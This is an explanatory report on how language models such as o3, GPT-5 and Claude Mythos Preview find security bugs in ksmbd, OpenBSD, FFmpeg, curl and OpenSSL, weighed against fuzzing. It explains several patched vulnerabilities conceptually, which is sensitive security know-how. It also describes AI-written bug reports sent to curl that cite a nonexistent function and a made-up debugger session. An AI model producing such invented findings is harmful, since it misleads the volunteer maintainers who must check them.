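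The second experiment was more realistic in this respect, because Heelan did not know the logoff bug existed and so could not have selected the code to suit it. One reader of his post, named Ryan, found the discovery unsurprising because the new bug was so similar to the benchmark bug. This objection has some merit, since both bugs involve releasing the same user object too early and the prompt asked for bugs of that type. But Heelan did not report giving o3 a description of the Kerberos bug, so this was not variant analysis in the usual sense. The model's input did include the faulty Kerberos code, along with thousands of other lines.

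Heelan's results also don't show whether o3 could have found other kinds of bugs, because his prompt asked for only one. For example, Jeon later fixed a null-pointer error in ksmbd's Kerberos code after another report through the Zero Day Initiative. The faulty call was just above the lines that caused CVE-2025-37778, so o3 had read it in every run.

Finally, someone had to recognise the correct report. Heelan had no crash check like Naptime's, but he knew ksmbd well, so he read the model's output, picked out the real bug and wrote the patches. Ryan argued that, strictly speaking, Heelan had made the discovery himself while reviewing the model's false positives, and that language models do not reason about code at all. Heelan replied that he was not claiming that models think like humans. He found it more useful to treat a model like a fuzzer, as a source of samples, and said it would not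 matter if 99% of them were nonsense as long as something could filter them. In this case Heelan did the filtering, and reading dozens of plausible but wrong reports takes an expert's time, while discarding a fuzzer's failed inputs does not.

### How much testing ksmbd had received

ksmbd was younger than SQLite and still had many bugs that ordinary methods could find. Mišetić had found a memory error in it in early 2023, soon after another researcher discovered a flaw that let an attacker take over a machine without logging in. A 2023 talk at the security conference HITCON covered fuzzing the kernel's network file systems, including ksmbd.

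Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025) gives the most detailed account of fuzzing the server. The firm extended the kernel fuzzer syzkaller with a description of every SMB command that the server supports. Most of these commands need identifiers for sessions and open files, so the harness had to extract them from the server's replies and use them in later requests. The researchers also altered ksmbd to get past its password check and raised the connection limit, which had blocked the fuzzer after a few minutes.

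Doyensec reported 23 bugs from this work, mostly use-after-frees and accesses outside a buffer. Torvalds merged a fix for one of the use-after-frees in the same batch as the fixes for Heelan's two. After several weeks the fuzzer had stopped reaching new code, but when the researchers gave it recordings of real SMB traffic as seeds, it immediately triggered another use-after-free.

By Doyensec's measurements, its fuzzer reached about 60% of the server's code and 70% of `smb2pdu.c`, the file that contains both of Heelan's bugs. But the firm left out Kerberos because a valid login was impractical to fuzz, so its fuzzer would have missed CVE-2025-37778 however long it ran. The server did not allow Kerberos logins by default until Torvalds merged a change in the development cycle for version 6.15, shortly before Heelan's experiment, so that code had probably seen less everyday use as well.

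The logoff bug is harder to explain. The harness covered the logoff command, the researchers had turned on support for several connections per session, and syzkaller could send requests in parallel. Doyensec was confident that a lack of parallelism had not caused it to miss any use-after-free. But its coverage figures show only which functions ran, not whether a logoff ever arrived while a second connection was in the middle of a request on the same session. The firm warned that its measure ignored such changes of state.

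The fuzzing was also on a small scale. Doyensec ran 20 to 30 test programs a second, or around two million a day if run nonstop, while SQLite's own fuzzer runs 500 million or more a day. The comparison is rough because each of Doyensec's programs could send several requests, but ksmbd had clearly been tested far less than SQLite. The logoff bug shows that o3 could find an error that experts had overlooked in code they had already repaired. It is much weaker evidence about how o3 would do on programs that fuzzers have tested for a decade.

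### Remote or local?

Heelan called the logoff bug a remote vulnerability, but for months its official severity scores were based on a local attack, in which the attacker already has access to the machine. The scores use CVSS, a standard formula that rates severity from 0 to 10. The history kept by OpenCVE (2025) starts with a score of 5.5 in May 2025, which was cut to 4.7 in June. The National Vulnerability Database added its own score of 7.8 in November, also based on a local attack.

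Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899*, a page from the Linux vendor, lists its own severity score of 4.7 beside the NVD's 7.8 and an 8.8 from cve.org, the official CVE site. Red Hat considers an attack difficult and expects only a crash, while the NVD considers it easy and allows for stolen or altered data. The cve.org rating differs from the NVD's only in classing the attack as a network attack rather than a local one. Red Hat does not say who set the highest score. It may have come from the kernel's own developers, since NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for kernel.org as of 06/15/2026* (2026) shows that they now supply scores and sometimes disagree with the NVD about whether an attack is local.

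The network rating fits the bug better, because ksmbd answers requests from other computers and the race begins with two such requests. But the attacker needs an account on the server, which all the current scores reflect. The Zero Day Initiative (2025) described a comparable locking flaw in ksmbd as remote with authentication required, which also fairly describes this one. The number of machines at risk was also limited, because an administrator usually has to choose to run ksmbd.

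Kernel developers have complained about these scores more generally. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), an engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ wrote that the scores do little to separate flaws that matter from those that affect almost nobody. Fixes can take a long time to reach older kernels. In late November 2025, seven months after the logoff patch entered the main kernel, Kalashnikov was still submitting it for the 6.6 series, an older version with long-term support.

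### Slice finds the Kerberos bug every time

In August 2025, a researcher who uses the name noperator published a much more reliable way of finding the Kerberos bug. The tool, which *slice* describes in detail, combines conventional static analysis with two OpenAI models. It starts from the whole ksmbd directory, 26,400 lines in 58 files, and does not need to compile the code.

A query for the static analyser CodeQL first searched for places where one function releases an object and another uses it, and returned 1,722 candidates. Slice then collected the source code around each one and kept the 217 in which a chain of at most three calls connected the two functions. A cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, checked whether the use could follow the release and whether both concerned the same object, which left nine candidates. The full GPT-5 model examined these more closely and kept one, the Kerberos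 bug.

Slice reported the right bug in each of ten consecutive runs, at an average cost of $3.35. One run also reported a possible flaw in a different part of ksmbd, which noperator had not yet checked.

GPT-5's ten out of ten is not directly comparable with o3's 8 out of 100, because the tests were very different. CodeQL's standard queries for this kind of bug had found nothing useful, so noperator wrote a broader one and confirmed that its results included the Kerberos bug before passing them to the models. GPT-5 was given a particular release and a particular use and had to decide whether one could lead to the other, rather than find the bug in thousands of lines. Since noperator did not run GPT-5 on Heelan's original prompt, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the newer model.

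Later models also seem to do better when given less code at a time. *Needles and haystacks*, by the code-scanning company Semgrep, describes April 2026 tests on a bug in the network file system of FreeBSD, another operating system. Given the whole file, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in 7 of 8 attempts, but only after suggesting something wrong, and GPT-5.4 did so in 2 of 8. Given individual functions, both models identified the function and the nature of the bug. Heelan had seen a similar effect with o3, which went from finding the Kerberos bug 8 times to finding it once when he gave it more code.

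Slice did not report the logoff bug in any of its ten runs, although the kernel version it examined, 6.15-rc3, is listed as affected. This is probably because Slice looks for a release and a use connected by a chain of function calls, and in the logoff bug they happen in separate threads with no such chain between them. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of o3's discovery with a newer model. A convincing repeat would now be difficult because the bug, o3's explanation and the fix have all been public since May 2025, and a newer model may have learned the answer in training.

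## Claude Mythos Preview: old bugs in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and a scan of 1,000 fuzzed projects

Heelan chose the code that o3 read and sorted its answers himself. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic left most of that work to their model, Claude Mythos Preview. They announced the model on 7 April, but Anthropic did not release it to the public, largely because of how well it found and exploited software flaws. The bugs it found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video in most browsers and phones. Unlike Big Sleep's first SQLite bug, both bugs had been in released code for many years.

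### A one-paragraph prompt

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scaffold. A container with no internet access holds the program and its source code. In a one-paragraph prompt, the researchers essentially ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find a security vulnerability. The agent then reads code and tests its guesses, much as Big Sleep did. It finishes by reporting either that it found no bug or that it found one, with a triggering input and steps to reproduce it.

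Many agents with the same prompt would keep finding the same bug, so the researchers assign each one a different file. They first have the model rate every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files. Another copy of the model then reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and not trivial. People check the most severe bugs before Anthropic reports them.

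The researchers still chose which programs to search, and they focused on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer makes these easy to confirm. The 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in Firefox were all real, though not necessarily exploitable.

### A number both before and after

The bug was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges them. Suppose a machine sends bytes 1 to 20 and bytes 11 to 14 get lost. In the original protocol, the receiver can only acknowledge everything up to byte 10, so the sender may repeat bytes that have already arrived. Selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets the receiver also acknowledge bytes 15 to 20. OpenBSD has supported SACK since 1998.

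The sender keeps a list of holes, the ranges that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. This example has one hole, from 11 to 14. When a new SACK message arrives, OpenBSD goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes that the message fills. If the message reveals a new gap further along, OpenBSD adds a hole at the end of the list.

This code contained two mistakes. First, it checked that the end of the acknowledged range was within the data it had sent, but did not check the start. This was usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

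Second, the code that added a hole attached it to the last hole in the list without checking that one still existed. If one message deleted the only hole and also triggered the addition of a new one, the pointer to the last hole would be null. That looked impossible, because the acknowledged range had to start at or before the hole's first byte to delete it, but after the highest byte acknowledged so far to add a new one.

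However, TCP's 32-bit sequence numbers wrap around to zero, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which in effect measures the shorter way round the clock. On a 12-hour clock, suppose the hole starts at 12 and the highest acknowledged byte is at 2. The number 7 is five hours before 12 and five hours after 2, so it meets both conditions. Genuine sequence numbers are always too close together for this to happen, but OpenBSD did not check the start of the range, so an attacker could supply a number about halfway round the clock. The kernel then deleted the only hole and tried to attach a new one, with no hole left to attach it to.

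The bug causes a write through a null pointer, which crashes the machine. The attacker cannot choose where the write lands, so the bug doesn't offer an obvious way to take control. But anyone who could reach an OpenBSD machine over TCP could crash it repeatedly, which is serious for an operating system used in firewalls and routers.

OpenBSD (2026) issued a patch on 25 March that added a check for each mistake. The first discards any range that starts before the earliest unacknowledged byte, and the second confirms that the pointer is not null before the kernel adds a hole. Either check would have prevented this crash. In place of the second check, the old code had a comment that the pointer was "not NULL", which could easily have reassured anyone auditing the file.

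### The price of the search

Anthropic spent under $20,000 on about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD. The runs produced several dozen findings besides the SACK bug, which was the most serious. The run that found the SACK bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The total works out to a few hundred dollars per finding, not counting the time people spent checking them. The agents worked on different files, so the 1,000 runs don't show how often an agent would find the SACK bug.

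### Slice number 65,535

The FFmpeg bug was in the decoder for H.264, a widely used video format. H.264 divides each frame into 16-by-16-pixel squares called macroblocks and groups them into slices. When the decoder smooths the edges between macroblocks, it sometimes has to check whether a neighbouring macroblock belongs to the same slice. It does this using a table that holds a slice number for each macroblock position.

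Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it. FFmpeg initially fills the table with 65,535 to mark positions that don't belong to any slice yet.

Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so the counter stays far below the marker. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice is numbered 65,535. When the decoder processes a macroblock in that slice at the edge of the picture, it checks the position beyond the edge, finds 65,535 and treats that position as a neighbour in the same slice. It then writes outside the buffer.

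The write covers only a few bytes. Anthropic did not consider the bug critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The marker dates from 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added H.264, but it became dangerous only when they reorganised the code in 2010.

People had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily since then. Google (2014) described two years of continuous fuzzing, which started on about 500 processor cores and grew to 2,000. But code coverage is a poor guide for this bug, as it was for Big Sleep's first SQLite bug, because a frame with 300 slices runs much the same code as a frame with three.

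Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated tools had hit the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. This figure counts how often the line ran, not the number of test videos. Anthropic does not say which line it means or how it counted. A full-HD frame has 8,160 macroblocks, so if the line runs once for each, about 20 seconds of ordinary video would reach five million. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone had tested this code.

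Anthropic spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg and found other vulnerabilities. FFmpeg had fixed three of them in version 8.1 by the time of the April report. Some of Anthropic's later findings also involved fuzzing. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, the record of a bug in an audio decoder, credits the discovery to Mythos Preview but names a fuzzing harness and says a "fuzzed input" triggered the error.

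### FFmpeg and the AI companies

FFmpeg's developers had not always welcomed bug reports from AI companies. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep reported a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a LucasArts video format. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* says the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. The developers objected that a trillion-dollar company was using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without sending fixes. They patched the flaw quickly, as TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* notes, but also asked for funding.

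In April 2026 FFmpeg publicly thanked Anthropic. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes the project's X account as saying that Anthropic had sent "real patches". When a user asked why the developers weren't angry about sloppy AI contributions, the account replied that the patches appeared to be written by humans. Both bugs were in old code, but the one Anthropic found was in a much more popular format and came with a fix.

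### A benchmark and a scan

In an internal benchmark, Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the worst crash from 1 to 5 in severity. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Opus and Sonnet each reached grade 3 only once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached grade 5, full control of a program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

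This scan is Anthropic's most direct evidence about fuzzed software in general. It suggests that many projects in OSS-Fuzz still contain crashes that a model can find in one attempt. But two entry points can lead to the same bug, so the 595 crashes may come from fewer than 595 bugs. Outsiders also cannot check the benchmark because Anthropic has not released it.

In the second effort, Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, according to a 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not say that these projects came from OSS-Fuzz. Its published findings include flaws in website software such as Joomla and the chat program Rocket.Chat, and some of these flaws let an outsider bypass the login. A fuzzer that looks for memory errors would not detect a login bypass, so the scan's totals don't measure what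 fuzzing missed.

The scan was part of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in their own software that they considered high or critical in severity. Those are separate from the vulnerabilities found in the open-source scan.

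Anthropic (2026) keeps running totals for its open-source work on a public dashboard. The latest figures found for this report date from 2 November. They cover all Claude models, so the increase since May is not due to Mythos Preview alone.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
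| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

These totals include bugs of every severity, but the May update gives separate figures for severe ones. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical, and reviewers had examined 1,752 of them. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were severe. Anthropic assumed that the same share of the unreviewed candidates would be real and severe, and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities.

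### What the reviewed candidates say about the rest

Anthropic gave priority to severe candidates, so those the model rated high or critical made up about nine-tenths of the candidates reviewed by May but only 27% of the total. Only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 lower-rated candidates had been reviewed, so the 90.8% figure is very weak evidence about that group.

Anthropic did not explain how it chose the 1,752 from among the severe candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from the security company Echo that the rate may only reflect the quality of the best candidates. The same article gives 281 as the number of projects scanned, but Coopersmith (2026) quoted that figure at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, as the number that had received reports.

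The November figures ease this concern somewhat. The share of candidates that proved real rose to about 96% among those reviewed after May, but it should have fallen if the reviewers had started with the best ones. However, the later candidates also came from newer models, and outside firms had still reviewed only 17% of the total.

The rate of "real" bugs in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the developers will not fix, perhaps because an attacker cannot normally reach the code. Anthropic found that many of its reports duplicated others, and it lowered some of its November totals to correct for this.

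### How severe, and how many fixed

The model was less reliable at rating a bug's severity than at identifying whether the bug was real. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Of the real bugs that the model had rated high or critical in the larger May sample, reviewers downgraded 31% to medium or low.

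Developers tend to be even stricter about severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for published bugs that both Claude and the developers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way. For example, Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but its developers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The source code alone may not show how people deploy a program or who holds its credentials.

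By November, developers had patched about 12% of the bugs Anthropic had reported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of fixes in May odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic's May update had already given three reasons for the small number. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, developers had sometimes fixed bugs without announcing it, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The first reason was weaker by November, more than 90 days after the update.

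Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found about five months into the project that Anthropic's public list of findings did not match the dashboard. The dashboard listed 421 bugs as patched, while the public list showed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. A withdrawal does not always mean the report was wrong, since Anthropic also withdraws entries to edit the details or because the bug was already known. Another 18 bugs had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

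Outsiders can verify some of Anthropic's claims. For each unpublished finding on the list, the company posts a hash, a short code computed from the text of the report. Once it publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had the report when it posted the hash, but not that the report was correct. The best independent evidence comes from developers who have fixed the bugs, as OpenBSD's did.

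### Small models and the right function

The most widely cited challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. Its researchers showed eight small or inexpensive models functions containing bugs that Anthropic had publicised. The models had no tools and answered in a single reply.

Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognised the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's network file server that Semgrep also used in its tests. The server copies data from a network packet into a 128-byte buffer without checking that it fits. One model used only 3.6 billion of its parameters (learned numbers) at a time. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fully explained the harder OpenBSD bug, although Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

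Fort acknowledges that this test skips the work of finding the right function. The OpenBSD prompt also revealed part of the answer. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, quotes the prompt's instruction to consider how the comparisons behave "with sequence number wraparound", which is the least obvious part of the bug.

Semgrep gave the same function, without that hint, to five models eight times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually noticed the missing check and the null pointer, but Opus recognised the wraparound in only one attempt and GPT-5.4 in none. When Semgrep supplied the whole file, no model found the complete bug.

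Recognising a bug is also less useful if the model reports bugs in safe code too. After a reader raised this point, Fort tested the models on the corrected FreeBSD function, most of them three times. Only GPT-OSS-120b classified it as safe every time. Three models reported a vulnerability in all three attempts, so their success on the original function is weak evidence that they could tell vulnerable code from safe code.

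AISLE then built a scanner that did not need a person to choose which function to examine. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes how GPT-5.4-nano, a cheap model, examined each file separately and then reviewed its own findings. In a test on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, it found the flaw in two of three attempts and correctly ignored the patched version in all three. The researchers also scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, which left hundreds of candidates. They closely examined only the 30 to 40 most promising. Some were real, including a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years. AISLE scanned OpenBSD too, but did not claim to have found the SACK bug again. Model costs for both scans and all the tests came to less than $100.

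The security company Vidoc also found the OpenBSD bug, using a publicly available model. It split files into smaller pieces and gave them to an open-source coding agent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Opus 4.6 found the bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models only partly identified the FFmpeg bug. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* puts the cost below $30 per file. Opus 4.6 came out before OpenBSD published its fix, so it probably was not trained on the fix. But Vidoc knew which program to search and what kind of result to expect.

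That advantage makes any repeat of a published discovery easier than the original. In *FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice table sentinel collision*, tosanjay says several teams rediscovered the FFmpeg bug with their own AI tools after Anthropic described it. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), a researcher who replicated finds of this kind with commercial models argues that the software around the model matters more than exclusive access to the strongest one. Finding new bugs is better evidence for this view. Theori's *You Don't Need Mythos* says the company's scanning product found every bug that Anthropic had highlighted, without anyone choosing the functions, and another 12 that Anthropic had not announced, five in OpenBSD's networking code and seven in FFmpeg. Theori was promoting that product, as Anthropic was promoting its model.

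Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance at turning known flaws into attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Reports of severe vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations had risen sharply in April and May, but so had spending on finding them, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs. In curl, which other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found just one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantage in bug-finding was probably that it made fewer false reports and better judged which bugs mattered. A fairer test of its ability to find bugs would give an older model the same prompt and the same $20,000 to spend on OpenBSD. Semgrep's eight attempts per model and Vidoc's three were much smaller efforts.

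## curl and OpenSSL: AI scans of two heavily tested libraries

Mythos Preview found only one real vulnerability in curl, which could mean that curl had unusually few or that the scan missed many. By comparison, OpenSSL's developers fixed 12 vulnerabilities in one day in January 2026. AISLE, which later tested small models on the bugs Anthropic had found, reported all 12.

curl is a program for transferring data over a network. Most of its code is in libcurl, a library that developers build into other programs. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, puts the number of installations at more than 20 billion. OpenSSL encrypts much of the internet's traffic. OSS-Fuzz runs fuzzers on both libraries, and security researchers have studied both for decades.

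### Invented reports and curl's bug bounty

In April 2019 curl began paying people who reported vulnerabilities through the HackerOne platform. A low-severity flaw earned about $500 and a high-severity one almost $5,000. About two-thirds of the first 477 reports described no bug, according to Stenberg's blog posts on the bounty, which end with *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

The security team could dismiss most of these within minutes. Long, well-written reports were a bigger problem because someone had to follow the whole argument to find the mistake. Language models made them easy to produce. An example in Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) names a function that doesn't exist and includes a made-up debugger session for a crash that doesn't happen.

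In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop" and that only 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Three or four members of the seven-person team reviewed each report, and each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it. At that rate, the eight reports that had arrived in the previous week would have taken between 12 and 96 hours of work. Stenberg was the only team member who worked on curl full-time.

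The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities stayed below 5%, and curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. By then the program had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. Stenberg put only part of the blame on AI. He also complained that people exaggerated minor finds and rarely helped to fix them, and he suspected that the money attracted bad reports. But there was no similar rise in HackerOne's figures for Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, and he could not explain why curl had suffered more.

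Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports had practically disappeared by October, a change he dated to the spring. Ending the bounty may have helped, but curl still received hundreds of unpaid reports within a few months, and AI had played some part in every one. Reporters could now have a model write a test that demonstrated the bug, which used to be a difficult part of their work.

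### Real bugs from AI tools

Good reports had begun to arrive during the flood of bad ones. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a blog post from May 2026, Stenberg credited AI tools, mainly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, with 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He thought a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities that received CVEs. AISLE counted five CVEs among its own findings before the Mythos scan, and curl's developers began using its tool on their code.

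Language models had therefore produced both the nonsense reports and the fixes. Much of the difference probably came from whether people checked the models' output. Stenberg later praised AISLE's reports as accurate and noted that skilled people were behind them, whereas many bounty hunters seem to have submitted whatever a chatbot told them.

Stenberg listed several advantages of these tools over conventional static analysers. They can detect when a comment doesn't match what the code does. They can check code for platforms where curl's developers cannot run their usual analysers. They can also use knowledge of network protocols and other libraries to find code that breaks their rules. But he had not seen AI find a new kind of bug, only more bugs of familiar kinds.

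### One vulnerability in 178,000 lines

The Linux Foundation had offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview, but it was delayed for weeks. Someone who already had access instead scanned 178,000 lines in curl's two main source directories and sent him a report, which arrived on 6 May.

The report called curl one of the most fuzzed and audited C programs in existence. It described new finds as unlikely in the busiest code, which handles HTTP/1, TLS encryption and the parsing of web addresses, and it listed no problems there. That expectation could also have led the model to search those parts less thoroughly.

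The model's report listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl and attributed this to the project's defensive programming. For example, curl's text buffers can grow only to a fixed limit, and its function for reading a number requires the programmer to set a maximum. These precautions prevent many out-of-bounds writes but do less to prevent use-after-free bugs, which depend on when the program releases an object rather than on its size.

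The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which meant only that the model had checked the source code a second time. curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, which it rated low in severity. The team counted three others as false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and it considered the fifth an ordinary bug.

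The report described about 20 bugs, including those the model did not classify as vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. The model was evidently better at finding bugs than at identifying which ones an attacker could exploit. It had similarly overrated the severity of bugs it found in other projects.

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools. He acknowledged that those tools had started with easier bugs to find, and that Mythos might do much better on other code. He still considered AI analysis in general far better than conventional analysis, and expected any project that had not yet tried it to find a huge number of flaws.

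### Vulnerabilities the scan missed

Stenberg's post prompted other researchers to search curl. On 24 June the project released version 8.21.0, which fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any curl release until then. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* lists four as medium severity and 14 as low. AISLE says it found six of them, the next AI company three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models one each. Version 8.20.0 was already out when Stenberg wrote his post, so most of the 17 vulnerabilities that Mythos had not reported were presumably in the code it had read.

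The oldest flaw dated from March 2001. To save time, libcurl keeps a connection open after a transfer so that later requests to the same server can reuse it. Some servers identify each client by a certificate. If an application switched to a different certificate, libcurl could still reuse the old connection and send the new request under the previous identity. This causes no crash for a fuzzer to detect.

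On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and filed 29 reports. curl's team assigned CVEs to six of them, all low-severity, and released the fixes on 2 September. Fort presents this as a six-to-zero win in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*.

The comparison's one strength is that Stenberg had published the zero before AISLE's scan. But curl's developers had already fixed what the other tools had found, so the result shows what AISLE could add, not which system finds more in total. Fort also doesn't say what happened to the other 23 reports.

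Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the most serious flaw on 15 September, a use-after-free found with OSS Scanner, the company's new service for scanning open-source projects. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. curl had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, as he noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

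The bug was in curl's code for HTTP/2, a protocol that lets several transfers share one connection. curl tracks each transfer with an object called a handle. If a server ended an upload in a particular way, curl closed the transfer but kept a pointer to its handle. The application then correctly released the handle, and curl used the old pointer during its final cleanup. A malicious server could in principle use this to run its own code on the user's machine, but that required so many conditions to be right that Stenberg thought a crash was much more likely.

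The flaw affects versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, according to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026). It was therefore fairly new, but it was already in the code when the Mythos report said there were no memory-safety vulnerabilities. The curl project's own list, *CVEs*, shows at least four more use-after-frees that were also present then. One had been in curl for more than a decade, and two were in the HTTP/2 code, which the Mythos report had listed as covered.

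The team brought the next release forward by two weeks to ship the fix for the serious vulnerability. Version 8.23.0, released on 14 October, still fixed 24 vulnerabilities, which Stenberg had called a record for one release cycle in his weekly note of 9 October. Eighteen came from an audit by AISLE, the fifth official outside audit of curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg put the company's total at 35 CVEs, more than any other group or person had found in curl.

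Stenberg wrote on 24 October that about ten new reports were arriving each day. From 26 October, the project asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained that the main developers were overloaded and that outsiders could now help assess the reports.

### Twelve vulnerabilities in OpenSSL

AISLE began scanning OpenSSL in August 2025 and found three vulnerabilities by the end of September. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) describes the 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed on 27 January. One was high in severity, one moderate and ten low. The advisory credits AISLE's researchers with reporting all 12, although someone else independently reported the moderate one about a month later.

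OpenSSL's developers investigated the reports, set the severities and published the flaws as OpenSSL vulnerabilities, so the bugs were almost certainly real. AISLE says it supplied steps to reproduce each one and proposed fixes, and its staff wrote or helped write five of the final patches. AISLE also reported six bugs that OpenSSL fixed before they reached a release.

The role of AI is harder to verify. The advisory names the people who reported the flaws and does not mention AI, so the claim that an autonomous system found them comes from AISLE, which sells that system. AISLE's announcement doesn't give the cost of the search or the number of its reports that OpenSSL rejected.

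AISLE dates some of the bugs to 1998. Seven of the flaws affect OpenSSL 1.1.1, from 2018, and three of those also affect version 1.0.2, from 2015, the oldest the developers checked. But the two most serious flaws were in newer code. The high-severity one affects version 3.0, from 2021, and later, while the moderate one affects only version 3.4 and later. Similarly, curl's flaw from 2001 was low in severity, and its worst one was recent.

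The high-severity flaw, CVE-2025-15467, concerns the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), a format for signed and encrypted messages used in secure email. Some CMS messages use a cipher such as AES-GCM, which hides the contents and detects tampering. The cipher requires an initialization vector (IV), a value that changes from message to message so that encrypting the same text twice gives different results. The recipient needs the same IV, so the sender includes it and its length unencrypted in the message.

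When OpenSSL read such a message, it copied the IV into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking that it would fit. An IV is normally only a few bytes long, but an oversized one causes an out-of-bounds write. This happens before OpenSSL can check the message for tampering, because the check requires the IV. An attacker therefore needs no key, only a program that will open the message. The write may cause a crash or, depending on the machine's other defences, let the attacker run their own code on it.

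This is a simple mistake, and AddressSanitizer would normally catch it when a fuzzer supplied an IV that was too long. The advisory does not explain why OpenSSL's fuzzers never did. One likely difficulty is that a CMS message nests fields inside other fields, each with its own stated length. A fuzzer that lengthens the IV must also correct the lengths of the fields around it, or OpenSSL may reject the message. Coverage offers little help with this, as with the SQLite and FFmpeg bugs.

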